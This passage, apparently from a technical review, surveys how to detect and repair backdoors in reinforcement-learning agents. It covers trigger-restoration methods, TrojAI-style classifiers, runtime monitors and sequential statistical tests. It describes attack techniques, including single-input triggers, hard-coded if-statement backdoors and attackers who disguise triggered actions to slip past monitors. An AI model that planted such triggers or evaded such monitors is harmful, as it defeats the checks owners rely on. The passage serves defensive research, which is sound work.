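What BIRD finds is a functional trigger, which matters when the tester tries to repair the agent. When Chen, Guo and colleagues retrained the COMA teams to ignore the restored trigger, the planted one still worked, and the teams won only 6.7% of games in its presence. The two triggers did, however, strongly activate many of the same neurons. Resetting the 10 to 30 most active neurons before retraining raised the win rate to 90.7%. (Vyas and colleagues use unusual activations for a different purpose, to notice a trigger while the policy runs.)

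Chen, Chin and colleagues, the Plan2Cleanse team, provide some independent support for BIRD's repair. In Pong, where a perfect score is 1, they found that it raised the agent's score under attack from 0.03 to 0.96. Repair with Neural Cleanse left that score at −0.04, and in Breakout it lowered the score under attack from 16.3 to 6.5. These figures concern repair, so they do not confirm BIRD's detection scores.

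### SHINE: explaining failures that have already happened

BIRD needs a clean environment for its tests. *SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the tester may not have one, because the attacker can access the same environment. It starts from recorded runs in which the agent failed and looks for the cause in two steps.

First, it fits a model that predicts the final reward of a run from its time steps. The steps with the largest weights best explain the outcome. In a failed run of a backdoored agent, these are likely to be the steps when the trigger was present.

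Next, it identifies which parts of the observation drove the agent's action at those moments. It multiplies every input by a mask value of 0 or 1 and searches for the mask that hides as much as possible while leaving the action unchanged. In the warehouse, a triggered robot would still turn left if the shelves and the loading bay were hidden, but not if the blue triangle were, so the mask has to keep the triangle. The restored trigger is the average of the inputs the mask keeps. For patches, SHINE also discards any result that covers more than a set share of the inputs, such as 5%.

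Yuan and colleagues score restored triggers from 0 to 1 by how closely they match the planted ones. In Pong, SHINE scored 0.998 and Neural Cleanse 0.268. In three competitive games where the opponent's actions are the trigger, SHINE scored between 0.93 and 0.98. But SHINE has an easier task than Neural Cleanse because it only has to locate a trigger in frames that already contain it.

This requirement limits what SHINE can do before deployment, because there are no triggered failures to explain if the trigger has never appeared. Yuan and colleagues say that 20 failed runs are enough, even when the trigger appears in only one time step in ten. But at that rate, 99.5% of fifty-step episodes contain the trigger at least once, so the experiment is weak evidence about a trigger that appears once in a thousand episodes.

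### What SHINE guarantees

SHINE has a mathematical guarantee, but it concerns the agent's return after retraining. Let π be the original policy and π′ the retrained one. Let J_op be the expected return in the possibly poisoned environment, and J_clean the expected return in a clean one. Yuan and colleagues derive

J_op(π′) ≥ J_op(π)

and

|J_clean(π′) − J_clean(π)| ≤ C · max KL(π(·|s) ‖ π′(·|s)),

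where C is a constant and the maximum runs over clean states. The first inequality holds because the retraining maximises a lower bound on J_op(π′) that equals J_op(π) when the policy is left unchanged. Any increase in the bound is therefore a real improvement. The second inequality means that a policy whose action probabilities barely change in clean states will earn nearly the same return there.

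The theorem uses the maximum divergence over truly clean states, but the algorithm limits the average divergence over states that SHINE classifies as clean. A large change in a few rare states could therefore satisfy the algorithm's limit and still make the theorem's bound loose.

Neither inequality limits the false-alarm rate or the miss rate. Yuan and colleagues recommend applying SHINE to any agent without first deciding whether it is backdoored. In their tests, this did little harm to clean agents. For example, one Breakout agent's score fell from 27.5 to 26.3 in the clean environment. Applying SHINE to every agent may suit an owner who only wants a safer agent, but it does not help an auditor who has to say whether the seller planted a backdoor.

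### The attempt to reproduce SHINE

Yuan and colleagues report that SHINE raised a backdoored Pong agent's average score from about 0 to 0.73 in the poisoned environment. Chen, Chin and colleagues could not reach SHINE's published performance, even after using the official code and exchanging several emails with its first author about the configuration. They therefore left it out of their Atari comparison and compared against BIRD and another defence instead.

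Other evidence is more favourable. In the comparison in *BehaviorGuard* (2026), SHINE restored patch triggers accurately and defended agents better than BIRD did. It was less effective against complex action sequences in competitive games. Yuan and colleagues had reported high scores in such games, but for a simpler trigger, an opponent standing still. *PolicyGuard* (2026) also adapts the public code as a baseline. The failed reproduction therefore doesn't show that the idea is wrong, but the results may depend on set-up details that are hard to recover from the code. Testers who plan to rely on SHINE should first check that it finds triggers they planted themselves.

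### Training a classifier on known policies

A tester can also look for backdoors without looking for the trigger. They train a classifier on features of many policies known to be clean or backdoored, so that it learns to tell the two groups apart. Acharya, Zhou and colleagues did this for reinforcement learning in 2023. According to Chen, Chin and colleagues, the classifier uses features extracted from observations, called universal Trojan signatures, and outputs a probability that an agent is backdoored. It requires the weights, clean data and a labelled set of agents, and it is designed for triggers that are patches rather than opponents' actions.

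Several members of that team also took part in TrojAI, a backdoor-detection research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the policies the organisers built.

| Environment | Task | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | Cross a line of lava at its one safe square | All numbers in the observation rescaled and shifted |
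| Randomized LavaWorld | Reach the goal past scattered lava | A cross of five lava squares in view |
| Colorful Memory | Remember an object and go to its match | A pattern of colours on the walls |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | Drive to a target and avoid an obstacle | Bystanders that flank or tail the vehicle |

Only the LavaWorld trigger requires tampering with the agent's input. The other three triggers are in-distribution, so a method that looks for a foreign patch would be based on a wrong assumption. In Colorful Memory, the coloured walls are out of view by the time the agent reaches the objects it must choose between, so it has to remember both the trigger and the object.

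In each round of the programme, the organisers released labelled models for training and kept the test models on a closed server. Teams could submit a new detector about every 12 hours. Because repeated submissions let teams tune a detector to the test set, the organisers held back another set of models to check for overfitting. The organisers also released fewer training models as the programme went on, in some rounds just one clean and one backdoored model.

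Across all types of model, Reese and colleagues found that analysing weights was fast and worked best on small networks with a reference set. Many policies are small networks, which suits this approach. But two clean policies trained from scratch can have very different weights, and these differences can hide the effect of a backdoor. Detection was much easier when an attacker had fine-tuned a known public model, because the tester could examine what had changed. Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach overall, especially on larger models.

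### Attacks the classifier has not seen

A trained classifier can only be expected to recognise backdoors that resemble those in its training set. Reese and colleagues report that methods developed for one type of model often failed on another and took considerable work to adapt. They ran some of their tests on Android malware detectors, small networks that read lists of app features and so are closer to simple control policies than to image classifiers. A gradient-based classifier had an AUC of 0.87 overall, meaning that it ranked a random backdoored model above a random clean one 87% of the time. Against one way of choosing triggers, its AUC was 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

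The choice of score also affects which detector ranks higher. For much of the programme, teams competed on cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. In one round, a team got the best cross-entropy, 0.147, by restricting its detector's output to 0 or 0.92. Another of its submissions separated clean from backdoored models better (an AUC of 0.992, compared with 0.958) but had a worse cross-entropy of 0.244.

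Besides varied backdoored policies, a tester needs many clean ones to show that a detector's false-alarm rate, α, is low. To show with 95% confidence that α is below 1%, the tester would have to run the detector on about 300 clean policies without a single false alarm. Those policies would also have to resemble the ones the detector will be used on later. This is feasible for someone who can train hundreds of grid-world agents in simulation, but hardly feasible for a firm that has bought one warehouse robot.

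### A trigger in a single number

Most of these methods were developed for images, but many control policies take only a few numbers as input. *TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on such policies that fixes one input at a chosen setting. The attack selects the input by its Shapley value, a game-theoretic measure of how much each input contributes to the policy's output, then uses gradients to find the setting that most strongly produces the target action. In four control tasks (Acrobot, BipedalWalker, Pendulum and Hopper), the triggered agents took that action between 94% and 99.9% of the time, and their normal performance remained close to the best observed.

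Li and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on agents from all four tasks, with five random seeds, and it found none of the triggers. The likely reason is that with such small inputs, a trigger's size barely helps distinguish a backdoored policy from a clean one. Pendulum's state is only three numbers, two for the angle and one for the speed. A clean policy will also react strongly, and correctly, to a sudden jump in the speed reading. Altering one number can therefore redirect both clean and backdoored policies, and no trigger can alter fewer. Pendulum, BipedalWalker and Hopper also have continuous actions, for which Chen, Guo and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both consider Neural Cleanse unsuitable. Only Acrobot has the kind of action space the method can handle.

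This result does not carry over to methods made for reinforcement learning. BIRD detects backdoors by the loss of reward they cause, which could still reveal a one-number trigger that makes a pendulum fall. However, its preference for smooth patches would need to change, because neighbouring entries in a list of joint angles and speeds need not be related the way neighbouring pixels are. SHINE's size filter would also need adjusting. Hopper's state has 11 numbers, so a single one makes up 9% of the input, and a 5% limit would reject the correct trigger. Better-adapted tools might well find these triggers, although inspection provably fails to detect some specially constructed backdoors, even with full access to the weights.

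## Detecting a trigger while the agent runs

Testers who miss a trigger before deployment can still detect it when the attacker uses it, because the agent then does something it would not otherwise have done. A monitor fitted to normal operation can raise an alarm then, even if nobody guessed the trigger in advance. But the alarm must come early enough for a safe fallback to prevent the damage.

How long a monitor has to detect a trigger depends on the task. In *PolicyGuard*'s experiments, triggered agents typically needed at least seven bad steps in a row to fail in Atari games, and ten in contests between simulated ants or humanoids. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy example in which one step is enough. The agent can go left, for no reward now and 1 at every later step, or right, for 1 now and nothing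 afterwards. The trigger makes it go right once. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, its return drops from 99 to 1, even though it earns 1 instead of 0 at the triggered step. A monitor that waited for rewards to fall would raise the alarm too late to prevent the loss. The published monitors therefore use earlier signals: the observation, the activity inside the network, or the choice of action.

### Filtering the observations

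Bharti and colleagues' defence removes from each observation whatever normal operation does not produce, before the policy receives it. It does not raise an alarm. The owner first runs the policy in a trigger-free environment and records the states, each a list of N numbers such as pixel values. The owner then finds the d directions in which these states vary most (the top eigenvectors of their covariance matrix), which span the safe subspace. During deployment, the owner projects every observation onto this subspace, which discards the part that lies in the other directions.

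In one experiment, the state was 32 bytes from the game Boxing's memory, and the trigger set an unused byte to 255. That byte is always zero in normal play, so its direction lies outside the safe subspace and the projection removes the trigger.

The defence has a mathematical guarantee. Let V* be the best achievable return, and V the return of the filtered policy while the attacker injects triggers. With high probability,

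V* − V ≤ L/(1 − γ)² · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_N) + ξ.

Here L limits how fast the policy's action probabilities can change with the observation, the λ terms are the variances of clean states in the discarded directions, and ξ is the error from estimating the subspace. The number of clean samples needed for a given ξ grows roughly in proportion to

dN / (g²(1 − γ)⁴ξ²),

where g is the gap between λ_d and λ_{d+1}. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this number by 10,000. More samples do not reduce the first term of the bound, which can be large. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100, so the bound says nothing unless L times the square root is below 0.01.

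The guarantee also requires that the policy be optimal in trigger-free states, that its action probabilities change smoothly, and that the trigger lie entirely outside the safe subspace. In-distribution triggers, which resemble normal input, can violate the last condition. In Breakout, Vyas and colleagues found that the filter neutralised a white square in the corner of the screen but not their own trigger, a missing tile. The ball knocks out tiles in normal play, so a filter that preserves the game has to preserve the directions in which tiles vary, which preserves the trigger too. Adjusting the size of the subspace, up to 28,000 dimensions, made little difference. The filter also took several days to run, longer than it took to train the agent.

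*ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) examines where the filter stops working. Its policy controls a mobile network from eight signals measured over 20 time steps, or 160 numbers. The researchers add an alarm that goes off when an observation lies further from the safe subspace than 99% of clean ones. The defence restored the full return under four kinds of attack, but for these tests they had removed the part of each trigger that lay inside the safe subspace, so the result mainly confirms the theory. When they let the trigger overlap with the normal signal, recovery depended on how much of the trigger lay outside the subspace, and the alarm did no better than chance. A nonlinear classifier still separated triggered from clean observations perfectly, so the observations contained evidence of the trigger that a linear filter could not use.

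Filtering can also harm normal performance. *BehaviorGuard* reports that filtering raised a Breakout agent's score from 33 to 221 when the trigger was present, but lowered it from 445 to 212 when it was absent. The paper's timing test fitted the filter to only ten clean episodes. If the score comparison also used only ten, more data might reduce the loss, since the filter preserved performance in Vyas and colleagues' test with 32,768 samples.

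### Watching the network's activations

A trigger that looks like ordinary input must still change the network's activations, or the agent would not act differently. Vyas and colleagues looked for this change in the backdoored LavaWorld agent, which walks into the lava when it sees a cross. They recorded the activations of 256 neurons in the policy network during 1,000 episodes with the trigger and 1,000 with the goal in view. Some neurons responded much more strongly to one than to the other.

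Their detector needs only clean runs for fitting. They recorded the activations of 64 neurons over 10,000 trigger-free episodes and set a lower and an upper limit from the distribution. The detector counts the activations outside these limits and flags the episode if the count exceeds a threshold. With the 2nd and 98th percentiles as limits, it caught 92% of triggered episodes, with 3% false alarms. About 4% of clean activations fall outside these limits, or two to three of the 64 neurons at any moment, so a few activations outside them don't indicate a trigger.

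The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of triggered cases caught against the share of normal cases wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random triggered case scores higher than a random normal one. Most of Vyas and colleagues' detectors had an AUROC above 0.95, and the best reached 0.98.

They tried nine pairs of limits with 80 thresholds each, and the 92% comes from the best of these 720 combinations. An owner without triggered episodes could not have identified that combination, although the high AUROC of most detectors suggests that the choice of limits matters little. A bigger problem is that the detector gives only one verdict per episode, and the agent may reach the lava before the count passes the threshold. Vyas and colleagues suggest studying how activations change over time, which might allow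 earlier alarms. The detection results also come from just one backdoored agent in a small grid world.

### Scoring unfamiliar behaviour step by step

PolicyGuard gives a score at every step and needs only the agent's observations and actions. Its score comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a variance to each prediction. The variance is small near the data used to fit the model and grows with distance from them. With a single noise-free data point and a common choice of model, the variance at distance r is

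1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²),

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. The variance is 0 at the data point, 0.63 at distance ℓ, and almost 1 at distance 3ℓ. This quantity is called the posterior variance, because it is the uncertainty that remains after fitting.

*PolicyGuard* fits the model on 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps each from a clean environment. A recurrent network condenses the observations and actions up to each step into a short list of numbers, and the Gaussian process learns to predict the episode's final reward from these lists. At run time, the monitor uses the variance of the prediction rather than the predicted reward. If the warehouse robot has often turned left at the end of a shelf, another left turn there gets a low score. If it turns left beside a blue triangle in the middle of an aisle, the score should be high because the combination is far from anything in the clean runs.

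The model was designed for complete episodes, but a monitor at step 30 does not have steps 31 to 200. PolicyGuard therefore builds pseudo-trajectories, each joining the 30 observed steps to the last 170 steps of a different recorded reference run. It computes the variance at step 30 for each pseudo-trajectory. The final score is the average of the middle half of the results, so a few badly matched endings have little influence. Accuracy fell with fewer than 64 pseudo-trajectories.

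The paper also proves that triggered steps have a higher expected score than normal ones. But the proof assumes that triggered steps lie further from the clean data than normal steps do, by at least a fixed margin, which is most of what an owner would want to know. The experiments are better evidence. They cover three Atari games with patch triggers (which the paper calls perturbation-based attacks) and four contests in which an opponent's actions are the trigger (adversary-agent attacks). The table gives the AUROC for individual steps. SHINE, Yuan and colleagues' method for explaining failures, had an advantage because it used the whole episode.

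| Game | PolicyGuard | SHINE | PolicyGuard, hard-coded backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.857 | 0.811 | 0.861 |
| Breakout | 0.869 | 0.817 | 0.878 |
| Space Invaders | 0.842 | 0.829 | 0.864 |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 0.766 | 0.781 | 0.827 |
| Run to Goal (humans) | 0.895 | 0.789 | 0.904 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 0.896 | 0.802 | 0.901 |
| Sumo | 0.881 | 0.816 | 0.881 |

PolicyGuard averaged 0.856 when the trigger was a patch and 0.859 when it was an opponent's actions. STRIP, a method adapted from image classifiers, did better on patches (0.900), but it needs the action probabilities. The last column covers backdoors written as an explicit "if" statement that switches to a failing policy. An owner who cannot read the code would not notice the statement. On these backdoors, STRIP fell to 0.482 and PolicyCleanse, the search method, fell to 0.503. PolicyGuard was unaffected because its score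 does not depend on how the attacker produced the behaviour.

The tests count only the first four steps after activation. An alarm at the fourth step would leave three more steps before the usual point of failure in Atari games and six in the contests. But an AUROC for single steps doesn't measure how often the monitor raises an alarm within those four steps. A test on Q-Incept, a 2025 attack by the group behind SleeperNets, gives a better indication. PolicyGuard caught 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, and flagged about 10% of normal steps in both. In Pong, the chance of missing all four steps would be 0.25⁴, or 0.4%, if misses were independent from step to step, and 25% if missing the first step always meant missing the other three. The true figure is probably between the two.

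### Tracking the action probabilities

BehaviorGuard measures how far the policy's action probabilities stray from their usual values. For each action k, the owner records the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of its probability over clean runs. The drift score at a step with probabilities pₖ is

½ Σₖ ((pₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)²,

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the warehouse robot's average probabilities are 0.2 for left, 0.2 for right and 0.6 for forward, all with a standard deviation of 0.1. A step with 0.25, 0.15 and 0.6 has a drift score of 0.25. If the blue triangle changes the probabilities to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the score jumps to about 41.

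*BehaviorGuard* scores a whole run by combining its average drift with the share of steps whose drift scores would be rare in clean runs, and flags the run if the result exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs. In contests, the opponent's behaviour makes normal drift more variable, so the method also measures how abruptly the pattern of drift changes between steps. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per episode, the full method caught 88% to 92% of triggered episodes in three contests. Without the extra measure, it caught 45% to 52%. These contests have continuous actions, which the paper elsewhere leaves for future work, so it is unclear how the drift score, a sum over separate actions, applies to them.

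The method can also intervene during a run. If the drift score stays above its 95th percentile for five steps in a row, the guard starts replacing the agent's actions, each with probability one half. It therefore never replaces the first four triggered actions. If an agent needs seven bad actions in a row to fail, and the drift continues, the chance that the guard replaces none of the remaining three is one in eight. If the agent needs ten, six remain, and the chance is one in 64.

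BehaviorGuard does not depend on reward, which helps against attacks that keep rewards looking normal. The paper scores each defence by the share of lost performance it restores, where 1 means a full return to the clean level. Against an attack that limits how far it alters the training rewards, BIRD, which looks for inflated predictions of reward, scored 0.64, SHINE scored 0.72 and BehaviorGuard scored 1.09. BehaviorGuard also scored 0.98 when the trigger was a patch that moved round the corners of the screen over four steps, and 0.95 when it was a sequence of actions in a team game. In ordinary attacks, it raised the win rate in You Shall Not Pass from 18.3% to 47.8%, close to the 48.7% of an agent without a trigger. It added about 18% to the time needed to run 1,000 Atari episodes.

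The replacement actions are crude, however. In single-agent tasks, the guard uses the most common action at the same step number in clean runs, wherever the agent is. This may work in Atari games because they tend to begin similarly. In a warehouse, "forward" might have been the most common action at step 30 because most clean runs were in an open aisle by then, but a robot facing a shelf at that step would do better to stop.

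BehaviorGuard also reports that backdoored policies drift when no trigger is present, which would allow detection before an attack. Measuring that drift requires a clean policy for comparison. If the buyer has none and fits the monitor to the suspect policy's own trigger-free runs, any drift in those runs becomes part of the baseline, and the monitor can detect only departures from that baseline.

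### From error rates to alarms

Uddin and colleagues set their alarm at the 99th percentile of clean observations, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 1% per step, or about 10 false alarms in an episode of 1,000 steps. If the errors were independent, only about one clean episode in 23,000 would pass without an alarm. PolicyGuard's 10% rate in the Q-Incept test would mean about 100 false alarms per 1,000 steps. An owner who can tolerate one false alarm in 100 such episodes needs a rate of about one in 100,000 steps.

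A high AUROC does not guarantee useful detection at such a low rate, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. Suppose the scores of normal and triggered steps follow two bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.856. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor would catch about 20% of triggered steps, and at one in 100,000 it would catch 0.3%. Real scores may not follow these curves, and the calculation may underestimate detection. At a 10% false-alarm rate, it gives a detection rate below 60%, whereas PolicyGuard caught at least 75% of triggered steps in the Q-Incept test. For choosing a monitor, the detection rate at a tolerable false-alarm rate is more useful than the AUROC.

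The PolicyGuard experiments sampled steps evenly from benign and backdoored policies, but a deployed agent may hardly ever meet a trigger, and the rarer triggers are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Vyas and colleagues' monitor had a detection rate of 92% and a false-alarm rate of 3% per episode. If one episode in 1,000 contained the trigger, then over 10,000 episodes the monitor would catch about nine of the ten attacks and raise about 300 false alarms, so only about 3% of its alarms would be genuine. That may be acceptable if each alarm makes a warehouse robot pause for a second, but it would not be if each alarm handed control of a car to its driver.

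Requiring several suspicious steps in a row, as BehaviorGuard does, reduces false alarms. If 5% of clean steps exceeded the limit independently, the chance of five in a row starting at a given step would be about one in three million. The real rate is probably higher because consecutive steps tend to be alike. For example, an agent in an unusual corner of the warehouse may stay there for several steps. A sequential test, which adds up evidence until there is enough for a decision, has the same problem if it treats the steps as independent. Waiting for more evidence also leaves less time for an alarm to help.

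Setting a strict threshold takes a lot of clean data. Uddin and colleagues use 2,048 clean states by default, so only about 20 of them lie above the 99th percentile. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000, an owner would need about 300,000 independent clean steps with no alarms. PolicyGuard's 20,000 episodes could supply 300,000 steps, but fewer than that would be independent, and a firm with one robot would need weeks to record that many episodes.

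### When normal conditions change

These monitors detect departures from the runs used to fit them, and a backdoor is only one possible cause. New lighting, a different floor layout or a replacement camera can all produce unfamiliar input. PolicyGuard remained accurate under small random noise in the observations, but its accuracy dropped clearly once the noise magnitude exceeded 0.2. It was tested only in simulation, and the paper lists noisy sensors and changing physical conditions as untested. *BehaviorGuard* warns that new opponents or an updated policy may require recalibration.

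Recalibration has its own risk, because any trigger present at the time will be treated as part of normal operation. If someone has painted blue triangles on the warehouse floor before the new clean runs, the robot's left turns beside them will count as normal. An in-distribution trigger such as the lava cross can also get into the data by chance. The owner can replay the recorded runs and check any failures, but could still miss a harmful action that does not reduce the return.

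### When the hidden behaviour looks normal

An attacker who knows about the monitor can try to make the triggered behaviour less conspicuous. *PolicyGuard* tests this in two humanoid contests. The attacker adds noise to the victim's normal actions until they score the same as ordinary play, then trains the agent to take these actions after a trigger. The agent did not learn the backdoor when 20% of the training data was poisoned, which is the usual share. Above 40% it learned the backdoor, but it also played worse without the trigger, and its triggered actions no longer had normal scores. In a separate test in Breakout, the attacker optimised the patch to lower the score, but the monitor still had an AUROC of 0.837 after refitting.

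These results are encouraging, but both attackers still needed the agent to fail. The warehouse robot that takes an equally short route past an open door makes the same kinds of moves, left turns and forward drives, as on every other trip. BehaviorGuard's drift score is especially weak here because it compares the action probabilities with averages over all states. If a clean robot turns left with certainty on a fifth of its steps and never on the others, the mean probability of turning left is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. A certain left turn in any state is then only two standard deviations from the mean. The paper leaves attackers who deliberately minimise drift to future work.

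PolicyGuard scores the action together with the observation, so it could flag the turn if the triangle makes the situation unfamiliar. But if the warehouse has always had blue triangles and the robot has used both routes in clean runs, neither the observation nor the action is unusual. Activation monitoring might detect a difference inside the network, but Vyas and colleagues tested it on an agent whose triggered behaviour, walking into lava, was nothing like its normal play.

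## Testing one suspected trigger from noisy samples

A tester who suspects a specific trigger can put the warehouse robot beside the blue triangle as often as they like and record what it does, whereas a monitor has to judge whatever happens during operation. If the robot's actions are partly random, the tester may need many trials to reach a verdict.

Suppose the robot steers with a single number, positive for left and negative for right. Beside the triangle, a clean robot's commands follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 0.5. In a backdoored robot, the trigger raises the mean by Δ = 0.1. These figures come from Shihab and colleagues, who trained policies to steer a simulated ant through a maze and measured action noise of about 0.5 at the maze's bottlenecks. They imposed the 0.1 shift, so it illustrates a weak trigger but doesn't show how strong learned backdoors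 are.

### Adding up the evidence

With normal distributions, the evidence that one command x gives for a real trigger is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio,

ln(p1(x)/p0(x)) = (Δ/σ²)x − Δ²/(2σ²) = 0.4x − 0.02.

A clean robot's commands average 0, so each contributes −0.02 on average. A backdoored robot's commands average 0.1, so each contributes 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.02 = +0.02 on average. So D is 0.02, as it was for the bent coin.

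If the samples are independent, the tester can keep a running total of 0.4x − 0.02 over all the commands. Each term has a standard deviation of 0.2, ten times the size of its average, so early totals are mostly noise. But the total's average grows in proportion to n, the number of samples, while its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n. After 100 samples, the total averages 2 or −2, with a standard deviation of 2. After 400 samples, it averages 8 or −8, with a standard deviation of 4.

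The likelihood-ratio test flags the robot if the final total exceeds a cutoff. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same number of samples and the same false-alarm rate α has a lower miss rate η. In this example, the test is equivalent to checking whether the average command is too far to the left.

### A fixed number of samples

The average of n commands has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. For α = 5%, the cutoff must lie 1.645 standard deviations above the clean mean of 0. For η = 5%, it must also lie 1.645 standard deviations below the triggered mean of 0.1. Both conditions hold when

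0.1 = 2 × 1.645 × 0.5/√n,

which gives n = 270.6. The tester needs 271 samples, and flags the robot if its average command exceeds 0.05. In general,

n = (z_α + z_η)²/(2D),

where z_α and z_η are the numbers of standard deviations that leave tails of size α and η.

Lowering the error rates takes fairly few extra samples because the tails of a normal distribution shrink roughly like exp(−z²/2). To bring both error rates down to a small δ, the tester needs a z² of about 2 ln(1/δ), and so about 4 ln(1/δ)/D samples. Reducing both rates from 5% to 1% doubles the sample size to 542. Each further tenfold reduction adds a little over 400 samples.

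If the tester holds α fixed and lowers only η, the miss rate eventually falls like exp(−nD) as n grows. Bruno, Vandenbroucque and Esposito (2026) state this classical result, the Chernoff–Stein lemma, in *Finite-Sample Binary Hypothesis Testing via Rényi Divergences*, and warn that such limits give no guarantee at a particular sample size. In the running example, setting exp(−nD) to 0.05 gives n = ln(1/0.05)/0.02 ≈ 150, little more than half of the 271 samples required. They also show that if the tester demands an α that shrinks exponentially faster than exp(−n·KL(p1‖p0)), the miss rate approaches 100%. Here KL(p1‖p0) is also 0.02, so the weak signal limits how fast either error rate can fall.

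### Stopping when the evidence is clear

A fixed test continues to the 271st sample even if the first 100 have settled the matter. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, described a test that checks the total after every sample and stops when it crosses one of two boundaries:

- above ln((1 − η)/α), flag the robot;
- below ln(η/(1 − α)), pass it.

With both target error rates set at 5%, the boundaries are ln 19 and −ln 19, or about ±2.94. Any sequence of commands that reaches the upper boundary is at least 19 times as probable for a backdoored robot as for a clean one. A backdoored robot's probability of reaching that boundary can't exceed 1, so a clean robot's can't exceed 1/19, or 5.3%. The same reasoning limits the miss rate. Checking the average against the fixed test's cutoff after every sample would not limit false alarms this way, because a clean robot would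 have many chances to cross the cutoff by luck.

The expected number of samples follows from Wald's equation: the average total at stopping equals the average number of samples times the average contribution of one sample. A clean robot's total stops near −2.94 about 95% of the time and near +2.94 the other 5%, so its average is

0.95 × (−2.94) + 0.05 × 2.94 = −2.65.

Each sample from a clean robot adds −0.02 to the total on average, so the test takes about 2.65/0.02 ≈ 132 samples on average. By symmetry, testing a backdoored robot takes about the same number. The true averages are a few samples higher because the last sample usually carries the total slightly past the boundary.

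The sequential test saves samples on runs in which the evidence builds up quickly. A fixed-length test must take enough samples to outweigh bad luck, and it takes that many on every run. By the 271st sample, a clean robot's total averages −5.4, almost twice the total the sequential test needs for a verdict. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer samples on average under either hypothesis.

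| Both error rates | Fixed test | Sequential test, average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 271 | 132 |
| 1% | 542 | 225 |
| 0.1% | 955 | 345 |
| 0.01% | 1,384 | 460 |

Lehmann (2012), in *Selected Works of E. L. Lehmann*, gives exact figures for a case that could describe a robot with two actions. A clean robot takes the suspicious action 5% of the time and a backdoored one 17%. With α at 5% and η at 10%, a test with a fixed sample size needs 57 samples. The sequential test needs an average of 31.4 samples for the clean robot and 30.0 for the backdoored one, while the approximation based on Wald's equation gives 30 and 25.

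These are averages, and individual runs vary a lot. In the steering example, about one run in ten takes more than 271 samples. A tester with a strict limit on robot time might prefer the fixed test, or cap the number of samples in the sequential test and accept slightly higher error rates.

### Weak shifts and forbidden actions

In the steering example, D = Δ²/(2σ²), so halving the shift quadruples the number of samples. The same holds for a choice between two actions that a clean robot makes equally often. If the trigger raises the probability of turning left from 0.5 to 0.5 + q, then

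D = −½ ln(1 − 4q²) ≈ 2q².

The cost is much lower if the trigger produces an action that a clean robot never takes. When the probability of that action rises from 0 to q,

D = −ln(1 − q) ≈ q.

The tester can flag the robot the first time it takes the forbidden action, with no risk of a false alarm. A backdoored robot passes only if it avoids the action in every sample, which happens with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The table compares the fixed sample sizes needed for a 5% miss rate, with the false-alarm rate α set at 5% for the common action and 0 for the forbidden one.

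| Shift q | Common action (50% base rate) | Forbidden action (0% base rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 270 | 29 |
| 0.01 | about 27,000 | 299 |
| 0.001 | about 2.7 million | 2,995 |

The forbidden action also means that the two error rates take different numbers of samples to reduce. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, analyse this case with prior probabilities. Suppose the rarer kind of robot makes up a fraction a of all robots, and the tester wants an overall error rate of a/10. The tester needs on the order of 1/q samples if backdoored robots are the rarer kind, however small a is, but on the order of ln(1/a)/q if clean robots are. This is because false alarms are already impossible, so the tester needs samples only to lower the miss rate.

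Between these extremes, the number of samples needed depends on how large the shift is relative to the base rate. Suppose a clean robot takes an action 1% of the time. If the trigger adds ten percentage points, D is 0.081, not far below the 0.105 for a forbidden action. If it adds a tenth of a point, D is about 0.00005, a twentieth of what it would be for a forbidden action. For shifts this small, the number of samples again grows with the inverse square of the shift, because the extra actions are too few to stand out from the normal ones.

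D can mislead when the trigger suppresses an action. Suppose a clean robot stops for no obvious reason on 1% of visits and a triggered robot never does. A single stop rules out the trigger, so D is infinite, but the tester still needs 299 visits to have a 95% chance of seeing a clean robot stop. Pensia and colleagues instead use the Hellinger divergence, which in their notation is

h² = 1 − Σ √(p0(a)p1(a)),

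where the sum runs over the actions. This quantity never exceeds 1. When clean and backdoored robots are equally common, the number of samples is of order ln(1/δ)/h², where δ is the overall error rate. For the missing stop, h² is 0.005, the same as for the steering example, and the two fixed tests do have similar sizes. For weak shifts like the one in steering, h² is close to D/4, so D gives the right scale.

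### Policies that are nearly deterministic

Many trained policies choose one action almost every time, which makes a strong trigger very easy to confirm. Shihab and colleagues measured the action probabilities of agents trained on a small version of Breakout. With six actions and about 10% random exploration, a clean agent takes its preferred action 91.7% of the time and each of the others 1.7%. The imposed trigger swaps the probabilities of the preferred action and one other, so D is 3.61. Either of these two actions moves the sequential test's total by 4.0, past the boundary of 2.94, while the other four leave it unchanged. The test therefore stops after 1.07 samples on average and is wrong less than 2% of the time.

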